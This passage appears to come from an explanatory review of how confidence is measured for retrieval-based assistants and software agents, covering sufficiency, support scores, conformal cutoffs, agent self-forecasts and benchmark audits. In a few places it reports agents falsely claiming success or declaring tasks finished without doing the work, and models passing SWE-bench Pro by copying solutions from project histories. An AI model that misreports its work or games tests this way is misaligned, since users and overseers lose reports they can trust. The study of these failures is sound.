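*Relevance* is the easiest to compute. A retriever may count the words that the question and the passage share, giving more weight to rare words, as the widely used BM25 formula does, or it may compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Last year's leave policy probably has nearly the same wording as this year's, so it will get nearly the same score by either method. The score is not a probability. BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, and developers often rescale them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A rescaled 0.95 means the passage scored close to the best one, which could itself be useless.

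Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, point out that "relevant" can describe anything from a passage that contains the answer to one on the same general topic. They propose *sufficiency* instead. Passages are sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient if there is no way to choose between them.

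Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system can do it before it replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases when it was given the definition and one example. A model trained to detect entailment (whether one text follows from another) agreed on 83%, even though it was also given the true answers. But a passage can be sufficient and still be false. Last year's policy, for example, is sufficient to answer how much leave the employee gets, even if the amount has since changed.

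*Support* concerns the answer the model gave. Passages that entail that answer are also sufficient, but sufficient passages do not always support the answer, since a model given a document that grants sixteen weeks can still answer "twelve".

Comparing the question, the passages and the answer cannot establish *source truth*. A system can use a document's date and publisher as indirect evidence, but an official page can contain a mistake and an old page can still be right.

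### From support to correctness

Every reply depends on either the right document or a wrong one. The probability of a correct answer is therefore the probability of having the right document and a correct answer, plus the probability of having a wrong document and a correct answer. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first, so

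P(correct) = P(right document) × P(correct | right document) + P(wrong document) × P(correct | wrong document).

Out of 1,000 replies like the employee's, 800 would use the right document, and 760 of those would be correct. The other 200 would use a wrong document, and 20 of those would be correct by luck. In total, 780 of the 1,000 replies would be correct, which gives her 0.78.

Support is 0.95 because the assistant carefully reads whichever document it has. It would give a supported answer in 950 of the 1,000 cases, including 190 in which the document is wrong. If a perfect checker blocked all the unsupported answers, at most 780 of the remaining 950, or 82%, would be correct, so the employee would gain at most four percentage points. If the retriever instead found the right document 95% of the time and nothing else changed, the probability of a correct answer would rise to 0.95 × 0.95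 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.91.

The last term of the formula is small here because a language model is unlikely to have learned one company's leave policy in training. For public facts it can be much larger. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient. They attribute most of this to questions that the models could answer without any passages. Some of the others were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and in some the automatic rater had mislabelled the passages. If the assistant had a 0.50 chance of being right with a wrong document, its overall probability of being right would be 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86.

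But the effect of retrieving the wrong document depends on which document it is. If the assistant retrieves something irrelevant, such as the canteen menu, it may ignore it and answer from general knowledge. If it retrieves last year's policy, reading it carefully will produce last year's answer. So following the source more closely makes the answer more likely to be right if the document is right, but less likely if the document is out of date.

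P(correct | right document) is also below 1 in practice. Even with sufficient passages, the models that Joren and colleagues tested sometimes answered wrongly, and they usually did so more often than they declined to answer. The models also declined less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. These drops would be welcome if the passages had always contained the answer, but in one of the three question sets the passages were insufficient in 55% of cases.

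A system that declined to answer whenever its passages were insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict mistakes from both the sufficiency rating and the language model's confidence. For one language model, when it was set to answer the fewest questions, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for that model on a harder set of questions.

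### A guarantee for the documents found

To estimate P(right document), a developer must find out how often passages with a given similarity score are the right ones. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a cutoff for a score to achieve a chosen error rate.

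They begin with questions for which the correct source document is known, collect the similarity scores of the correct passages, and choose a cutoff that about 90% of them reach. If there are 99 scores, the cutoff is the tenth lowest. If the next correct passage comes from the same kind of question and search, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the cutoff. The argument works whatever the scores measure, as long as the old and new passages are *exchangeable*, which means that they are equally likely to have come in any order.

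This guarantees that a correct passage has a 90% chance of being accepted. The formula that Geissler and colleagues print instead gives the chance that an accepted passage is correct, although they describe the guarantee properly later in the paper. These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 retrieved passages are correct, and the cutoff accepts 90 of the correct passages and 360 of the incorrect ones. The guarantee holds, but an accepted passage has only a 90/450 = 20% chance of being correct. A user who saw "90% guaranteed" next to a passage would almost certainly think that passage had a 90% chance of being correct.

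Geissler and colleagues tested the cutoff on 13 sets of questions, retrieving ten passages per question with BM25. They checked it by counting the questions for which at least one passage passed, expecting about 90%. The share was between 89 and 98% in ten of the sets, 82.7% in a set about product manuals, and 75.8% and 61.4% in two sets of financial questions. In the financial sets, the correct passage was often missing from the retriever's top ten. The cutoff had been set using only the correct passages that the retriever found, and these were not representative, so the passages were no longer exchangeable. The check is fairly weak because a passage can pass without being correct. A share near 90% suggests that the method suits the data, but it does not mean that 90% of the questions had the right document.

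Discarding passages below the cutoff helped most where retrieval was already good. On one set of expert questions, the share of answers that a second model judged consistent rose from 53.0% to 59.5%. On the two financial sets, it fell from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. Geissler and colleagues therefore recommend running the check before relying on the guarantee. In all these experiments, the "correct" document was the one the question set's makers had attached to the question, so the guarantee does not cover whether that document was true or current.

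### Estimating support

The same paper estimates support with a separate classifier. A language model gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the preceding text as it generates each token. Geissler and colleagues calculated how much attention each passage received relative to the passages and the answer so far, then trained the classifier to predict from these ratios whether another model would judge the answer consistent.

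They report in their abstract that the method can detect inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%". The figure is an AUROC of 0.77, which measures only how well the scores rank answers. The share of inconsistent answers that the classifier catches depends on where a developer sets the threshold, and could be higher or lower than 77%. Performance dropped by as much as 16% when they applied a classifier to question sets it had not been trained on.

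A version that included attention to the question and the system's instructions did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the version without it, because they suspect that the better-scoring classifier had partly learned which kinds of question tend to go wrong, such as questions about finance. If so, its score partly measured competence, and a developer who went by AUROC alone would have chosen the classifier whose score reflected the sources' support less.

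*A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhang and Kao, 2025) presents CRUX, a method that measures how much a document changes the model's answers. CRUX samples ten answers with the document and ten without it, then calculates the semantic entropy of each set. Suppose that without the leave policy, the assistant's answers are spread evenly over four lengths of leave, which gives an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With the policy, nine answers are "sixteen weeks" and one is "twelve weeks", which gives an entropy of 0.33. The difference of 1.06 indicates that the document removed most of the uncertainty.

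A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have known the answer already or may still be confused after reading the document. CRUX therefore also measures how similar all twenty answers are to one another, and a small neural network combines the two measures into a confidence score. Yuan and colleagues compared CRUX with six other methods on five sets of questions, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion. CRUX had the highest AUROC in all ten comparisons, at 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama and 0.75 to 0.91 for Qwen, though in three of them its lead was less than 0.01.

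These results apply only when the system already has a good document. For their three general question sets, Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the accompanying text could answer, and their method assumes that the text is informative. They therefore tested confidence about P(correct | right document), which is 0.95 for the employee, not the overall 0.78. Last year's policy would reduce the entropy just as much as this year's. Yuan and colleagues leave the relevance of documents and the reliability of sources to future work. They also used an unusual success criterion, counting a case as correct if most of the sampled answers were correct, so the target is closer to what the model usually answers than to the single answer a user would receive.

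### How passages change a model's confidence

A developer can also skip the separate estimates and ask the model how confident it is in its answer after it has read the passages. The stated confidence then refers to whether the answer is true, and the passages are part of the information behind it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models read three passages from Wikipedia, answered a question and gave their confidence as a percentage. Averaged over four sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever.

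To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage that contained the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to be unhelpful. Calibration deteriorated most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer, and ECE rose by an average of 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. The models' average confidence hardly changed, so they seem to have picked one of the conflicting answers and stated it as confidently as if there were no conflict. When the extra passages were merely unhelpful, average confidence went up, even if the passages had nothing to do with the question.

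Token probabilities can be affected in the same way. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, placed three documents from unrelated questions before each multiple-choice medical question. The average probability that Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, assigned to the wrong answers it chose rose from 0.51 to 0.80, while its accuracy stayed at 52%. But a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters showed almost no change (0.55 to 0.54), so not all language models behave this way. Both studies used models that are small or old by current standards, and it is unclear how the largest systems would behave.

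Liu and colleagues then trained their models to ignore irrelevant passages, and to fall back on what they had learned in training if the passages contradicted each other or none of them helped. Each model was trained on about 2,000 of its own responses, selected because the model had judged the passages correctly, followed these rules and given a confidence close to the outcome. Compared with asking only for an answer and a confidence, this reduced ECE by 0.109 on average, to between 0.26 and 0.34. Training on the answers and confidences without the judgments of the passages helped much less, and made two of the four models worse. Explicitly assessing the passages therefore seems to matter, although Liu and colleagues caution that they have not shown better assessments to be the only cause of the improvement. The improved figures are still above 0.25, a level that Liu and colleagues describe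 as unsatisfactory.

The rule about contradictions is also questionable outside general knowledge. If the assistant finds both this year's leave policy and last year's, what it learned in training will be of little use, and it should compare the dates instead. The rule makes sense when the model has no way to tell which passage is true, as in the experiments, but company documents often include the information needed to choose.

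### What vendors' scores measure

Commercial services sell checks of whether a source supports a response, as a safeguard against false answers. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies run language models, offers a "contextual grounding check" that gives a response two scores from 0 to 1. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the *grounding* score measures whether the response is accurate "based on the source", and the *relevance* score measures whether it answers the user's question. In AWS's example, the source gives the capitals of the United Kingdom and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

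"Relevance" here compares the response with the question, whereas in retrieval it compares a passage with the question. Neither score measures whether the company supplied the right source. If the assistant takes "sixteen weeks" from last year's policy, the answer should pass both checks. The answer should fail the grounding check if the assistant ignored that policy and happened to give the correct figure. With a threshold of 0.7, AWS would then block the correct answer as a hallucination.

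The numbers are not frequencies either. AWS offers two versions of the check, which can give the same response different scores, partly because the older one penalizes reasonable inferences that the source does not state. AWS advises customers who switch versions to retest their thresholds on their own data. Its technical reference, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, describes the score only as "generated by contextual grounding filter".

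Google's equivalent returns a "support score", also from 0 to 1. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* says that the score indicates how much the answer agrees with the supplied texts, "loosely approximates" the fraction of claims that those texts support, and indicates the "overall accuracy of the response". The Google Cloud reference for programmers gives only the fraction of claims. These descriptions would be equivalent only if the supplied texts were true and complete. That condition is easy to forget because Google calls the texts "facts", even if they are out of date, as last year's leave policy would be.

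One of Google's examples shows why it matters what a score measures. The answer has two sentences: James Cameron directed *Titanic*, and it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Its support score of 0.54 is reasonable as the fraction of the answer that the supplied texts support, since they support one of the two sentences. The same score would be badly wrong as the probability that the whole answer is true, because Brad Pitt was not in the film. In another example, the texts support both sentences but the score is 0.95, so the score only approximates the fraction supported.

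Vendors have good reasons to measure support. The check needs only the texts, Google's takes less than half a second, and a vendor can't know which of a company's leave policies is in force. If a customer keeps its documents accurate and up to date, P(right document) may be close to 1, and support will then be a fair guide to correctness. But the employee doesn't know how well her company maintains its documents. Some users take confidence to mean fidelity to a source. If she instead takes a support score of 0.95 as her chance of getting sixteen weeks, she is assuming that the company's documents are accurate and current, which neither the vendor nor the assistant has checked.

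## Confidence that the task will succeed

The employee also told the assistant to file her leave request, which can go wrong even if "sixteen weeks" is correct. The assistant has to open the personnel system, find the right form, fill it in and submit it. In doing so, it acts as an *agent*, a language model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. One complete attempt at a task is called a *run* or an *episode*. Task confidence is the probability that the episode will succeed, and it can change after every step.

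### Steps and episodes

An agent that states a confidence at each step could mean either the step or the whole job. A step can be wrong in an episode that succeeds, for example if the assistant opens last year's policy, notices the date and goes back for the current one. Every step so far can also be right in an episode that fails, because the hard part is still to come. (Multiplying the confidences of the steps does not solve the problem, for reasons that a later section covers.)

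Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the episode target formally. The confidence at step t should be close to

P(Y = 1 | h_t),

where Y is 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 if not, and h_t is the history so far, meaning the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. Hathidara rejects the alternative, P(this step is correct), because a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be correct at any point and "correct" becomes ill-defined. This seems slightly too strong, since a judge could simply accept several actions. But the judge would need a rule for choosing them, and any sensible rule would ask whether an action makes success more likely, which leads back to the outcome of the episode.

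Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to state this probability with each action. The model made six attempts at each task, and each stated confidence c received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was the outcome of that attempt. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so its expected value is highest when the model states the true probability. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. The agent still completed about 20% of its episodes.

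Much of that improvement came from lowering every confidence. The average fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes. That share is far below 20% because failed episodes had more steps. An agent that always stated 6% would therefore look well calibrated over steps, but much too pessimistic to someone who asked it once per episode.

The ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps of each episode rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Hathidara restricted this comparison to early steps because, over whole episodes, a rule that ranked earlier steps above later ones did better than any of the trained agents. Among attempts at the same task, training made no clear difference (AUROC was 0.606 before and 0.585 to 0.661 after). So the agent had learned which tasks it tends to fail, but not how to tell whether the current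 attempt was going well. In a set of text adventure games, it did get better at comparing attempts in their first few steps, although Hathidara could not establish that the confidence reward was the cause.

### Before, during and after a programming task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls task confidence P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", by analogy with P(IK). It defines P(IS) as the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time.

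They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. The agent has to change existing code, on average 107 lines in four files, and tests that it cannot see decide whether the change works. Three models attempted the tasks: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the attempt, it looked at the work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished *patch*, the proposed change to the code. In a further version, the prompt told the reviewer to hunt for bugs before giving an estimate. The average estimates, in percent, were as follows:

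| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Before | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After, hunting for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

After execution, the estimates were 34 to 55 points too high. They had fallen during the run, but the drop didn't help identify failures, because estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

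Hunting for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a plausible one-line patch that turned out to fail. A bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the patch 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered estimates equally for good and bad patches, so a developer could do as well by lowering all the scores. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but there were so few tasks that this could be chance.

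Estimates made before execution tended to discriminate better than those made after, but none of the differences is statistically significant. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (for Claude, 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after). All three differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in four. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. On one task, the early estimate was 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

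### A future run and a finished patch

The estimate also refers to different things at these stages. Before execution, it refers to a future run, and the correct estimate is the model's success rate on that task. After execution, it refers to a particular patch, which either works or does not. Finlay and colleagues drew the same distinction for answers.

The stage at which confidence is stated affects how high the AUROC can go. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at half of the tasks and 20% of its attempts at the other half. A forecaster who knew these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.71, because nobody can tell in advance which attempts at a given task will succeed. A reviewer who could always tell whether a patch works would have an AUROC of 1. Claude's 0.64 before execution may therefore be fairly close to the best possible, while its 0.55 after execution is far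 below it. If the difference between the stages is real, the reviewers did worse, relative to what was possible, than the raw figures suggest.

A developer needs the estimate about a future run when deciding whether to give the agent a task, and the estimate about a particular patch when deciding whether to accept it.

### Agents that forecast their own runs

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks, and allowed 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent stated the probability that it would succeed before its tool calls ran out. They tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5.1, and five Claude models, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

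All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which at first improved their AUROC, but it also rose gradually on tasks they later failed, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. AUROC often recovered when the agent reflected on its finished work. Models that reason before acting did no better than the others.

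This is the opposite of the falling estimates in Kaddour's experiment, which used different models, tasks and judges. Barkan's agents assessed their own work, while Kaddour's team had a fresh agent inspect an agent's work using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. A developer should probably not assume that a monitor's confidence will rise and fall with the agent's own.

To test how overconfidence affects earnings, Barkan and colleagues ran another experiment in which they offered models nine short programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could do about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which is some evidence that those probabilities inform their decisions. But the average stated probability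 stayed above 50% for every model, even after repeated failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn more, mostly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by choosing better ones.

### When confidence becomes informative

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models as agents answering difficult questions, most of which require long web searches. The models were GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. At the final step, the models' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

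Li and colleagues attribute this to *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 switches. Early confidence therefore often refers to a line of search that the agent later abandons. After the last switch, confidence became steadily more informative on both hard and easy questions.

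The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. In the main experiments, the prompt asked for confidence that "this step will yield high-value, relevant information", but Li and colleagues compared that number with the outcome of the whole episode. Halfway through the episode, the average confidence was 77% and the success rate 31%. An agent could be right that 77% of its searches will find something relevant and still answer only 31% of questions correctly, so what they call overconfidence may partly reflect the difference between what the prompt asked about and what they measured.

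They also tried two other prompts with one of the models, and confidence again became informative only late in the run. Both prompts asked whether continuing along the current path would lead to the correct answer. This is closer to the episode target but still differs from it, because an agent about to abandon a hopeless path may have a good chance of succeeding by another. So the experiments do not show how well these agents would predict success if asked for P(Y = 1 | h_t) itself.

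The late rise is also less marked in other kinds of work. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, the AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that starting again in a new direction is harder there because commands change files, and only half of these runs contained a switch.

In web research, restarting the whole run when the agent's final confidence was low gave more correct answers, for a similar number of steps, than having the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. This favors waiting until the run ends before acting on the agent's confidence. Monitoring by another model may help earlier in the run. When GLM-5.1 watched GLM-4.7's runs for signs such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC halfway through was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence.

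### Newer models

Results on more recent models are mixed. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agents' final reports on whether they had solved the task agreed with an independent check in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. Agents working in Lean can probably check much of their own work before reporting, which most agents cannot do.

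*AgentTime* (2026) had models estimate how their programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little relation to the results. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. These estimates refer to the share of tests a program passes. The probability that it passes all of them can be far lower, just as a long reply can be unlikely to be entirely correct even when most of its claims are.

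This evidence suggests that overconfidence is not universal, and that agents report much more accurately when they have a reliable way to check their work. But none of it repeats Kaddour's experiment on newer models, so we can't tell from it how much the gap between 73% and 35% would have narrowed.

### Three kinds of success

In most of these studies, "success" means passing a test. Solving the user's problem and staying within the user's instructions are separate outcomes. The personnel system may accept a twelve-week leave request that passes every automatic check but leaves the employee a month short. Or the assistant may file the right request but copy in her manager after she told it not to. A single confidence estimate for the task cannot cover all three outcomes unless they always happen together.

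*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) gives examples from office work. GPT-5.5 produced calendar files that looked valid but scheduled people when they were unavailable. Claude Opus 4.7 often produced polished documents that ignored security constraints or failed to record exactly where information came from. In contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right code change by number but failed the test because it left out the "#", though the answer would probably have satisfied a user.

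An agent may also announce that it has finished without having done the work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses language models as judges to detect this. Its shortest prompt asks only whether the task is complete and provides two fields, "completed" and "confidence". If the judge returns "false" and 0.9, the 0.9 could mean that the task is 90% likely to be complete, or that the verdict of "false" is 90% likely to be right. The second reading is more natural and implies a 10% chance that the task is complete, but a program that routes work by this number could easily treat that chance as 90%.

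### What the SWE-bench Pro audit changes

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to each task, found 249 (34.1%).

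Many of the faults cause tests to reject correct work. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The two audits are roughly compatible, since OpenAI also counted tests that are too easy to pass.

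If the stated confidence refers to passing the hidden tests, the audit does not change Kaddour's figures, because the models were badly wrong about which patches would pass. But the reviewers could not see those tests, and their prompt asked whether the patch was correct. The tests are a faulty measure of correctness, so some of the patches counted as failures may have been correct.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Kaddour's 100 tasks were a random sample, so about 30 of them may be broken. Suppose that the tests for these 30 reject every patch. GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes then all came from the 70 sound tasks, a rate of 50%. If it wrote correct patches equally often for the broken tasks, its true success rate was also 50%. In the extreme case, where its patches for all 30 broken tasks were correct, the rate was 65%. The same calculation for each model gives, in percent:

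| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after execution | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Passed the tests | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Correct, if equally good on broken tasks | 50 | 31 | 39 |
| Correct, if right on every broken task | 65 | 52 | 57 |

On the more reasonable assumption, the models were still overconfident by 22 to 46 points. In the extreme case, Claude's overconfidence nearly disappears, but that would require Claude to have solved all of the broken tasks and only 39% of the sound ones. Both rows may also overstate how many tasks the models solved, because tests that check too little will have passed some incomplete patches. The overconfidence therefore seems real, but comparing 73% with 35% makes its size look much more certain than it is.

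Broken tests would also lower the AUROC, since a reviewer who rightly approves a patch loses credit when the tests reject it. But even in the extreme case, a reviewer who always knew whether GPT-5.2-Codex's patch was correct would have an AUROC of 0.77. The actual AUROC was 0.58, so broken tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Barkan's longer experiment has a different weakness, which is that it used SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew support for that benchmark in February because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that some of its problems had appeared in models' training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI has now retracted that advice. Contamination should raise the success rate, so it would tend to hide overconfidence rather than create it.

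Models have also passed SWE-bench Pro's tests without working out the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied patch passes the tests and may well solve the user's problem, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a similar problem with nothing to copy.

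## Confidence in the system's competence

Confidence in a system's competence can mean confidence that it can answer a given question, that it does well on questions of that kind, or that the question falls within what its developers built and tested it for. When a model writes a patch, for example, whether it could solve a similar programming problem with nothing to copy is a question about its competence, not about that patch.

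A system's accuracy across a topic, its accuracy on a particular kind of question and its intended scope can differ widely. The workplace assistant answers 88% of leave questions correctly, but suppose it answers a question about adopting a child from abroad correctly only 20% of the time, because the policy covers it in an obscure footnote. The developers still meant the assistant to handle such questions, since they are about leave. The assistant would probably name the capital of France correctly every time, although nobody designed or tested it for geography. For the adoption question, a developer could defend reporting confidence in the assistant's competence as either 88% or 20%, and the label "within scope" would also be accurate.

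### P(IK)

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability a model assigns to its answering a given question correctly. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, the true value is the share of its answers that are correct when it samples each token with exactly the probability it assigns.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) trained models to predict how often they would answer a given question correctly. The paper sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and marked them. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". A small extra output, called a value head, was added to the model, and the two were trained together to predict the label from the question alone. The prediction that best fits 20 positive and 10 negative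 labels is 2/3, so the head learns a success rate even though each label is only yes or no. The paper also tried having the model write a percentage in reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?", but early experiments brought no major gains.

P(True), the same paper's measure for judging a finished answer, concerns a fact about the world. For example, the answer that George Washington was the first US president is correct whichever model proposed it. P(IK) concerns the model, so two models can properly have different values for the same question.

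A value head might still learn only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models with the same design but different training text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. P(IK) therefore reflects something about the particular model, but perfect self-prediction would have produced much larger differences. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B learned to predict A's successes as well as A did (AUROC 0.863 for both), while A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's (0.846 against 0.872). The heads seem to have learned mostly how difficult questions are in general.

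The heads also performed worse on unfamiliar tasks. One trained only on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't (AUROC 0.93), but it gave the wrong probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.194, against 0.042 for a head whose training included arithmetic. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, the same trivia-trained head gave low values to everything, and its AUROC was 0.61.

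P(IK) did change sensibly with the documents in the prompt. A model with 52 billion parameters gave 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Before a system searches for documents, its competence at a question is therefore an average over the documents it might find, and after the search it depends on the ones it found.

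The name "I know" slightly overstates what P(IK) measures. Kadavath and colleagues give the example, which they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its true P(IK) would be about 0.75 even if it knew nothing about composite numbers.

### Capability calibration

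Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the same success rate as a standard for judging confidence. For a question x, they define a model's *expected accuracy* as

μ(x) = P(C(x, ŷ) = 1),

where ŷ is an answer sampled from the model, and C is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. A confidence s has perfect *capability calibration* if s = μ(x) for every question. They call the usual standard *response calibration*, because it compares confidence with the correctness of a single response.

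Capability calibration is stricter in one respect. Showing 88% under every answer about leave would satisfy response calibration, but would satisfy capability calibration only if the assistant had an 88% success rate on each question separately, including the one about adoption.

The standards also differ in how they depend on the system. Once the answer "sixteen weeks" has been given, its correctness does not depend on which model wrote it, and a different model could judge whether it is correct. But μ(x) can change whenever the developers change the model, its sampling settings or the documents in its prompt.

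Yang and colleagues measure both kinds of calibration with squared errors, as in the Brier score. The response loss for one answer is (s − C)², and the capability loss for a question is (s − μ)². They prove that, averaged over questions,

capability loss = expected response loss − variance of C.

C is always 0 or 1, so C² = C, and the expected response loss is s² − 2sμ + μ. The capability loss is s² − 2sμ + μ². The difference is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise.

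Suppose that a model's true success rate on a question is 0.6 and it states a confidence of 0.6. The response loss is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when the model is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, so the expected response loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Subtracting the variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, leaves a capability loss of 0. If the model stated 0.95 instead, the expected response loss would be 0.3625 and the capability loss would be 0.1225, which is (0.95 − 0.6)². In practice, the success rate has to be estimated from samples, with a margin of error of about 30 points for ten samples and about 10 points for the 100 that Yang and colleagues draw.

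The 0.24 comes from the randomness of the model's answers, and no estimator that uses only the question can avoid it. Because it is the same for all such estimators, subtracting it doesn't change their order, so the two standards will on average rank them the same way. The rankings can differ only when an estimator also uses the answer.

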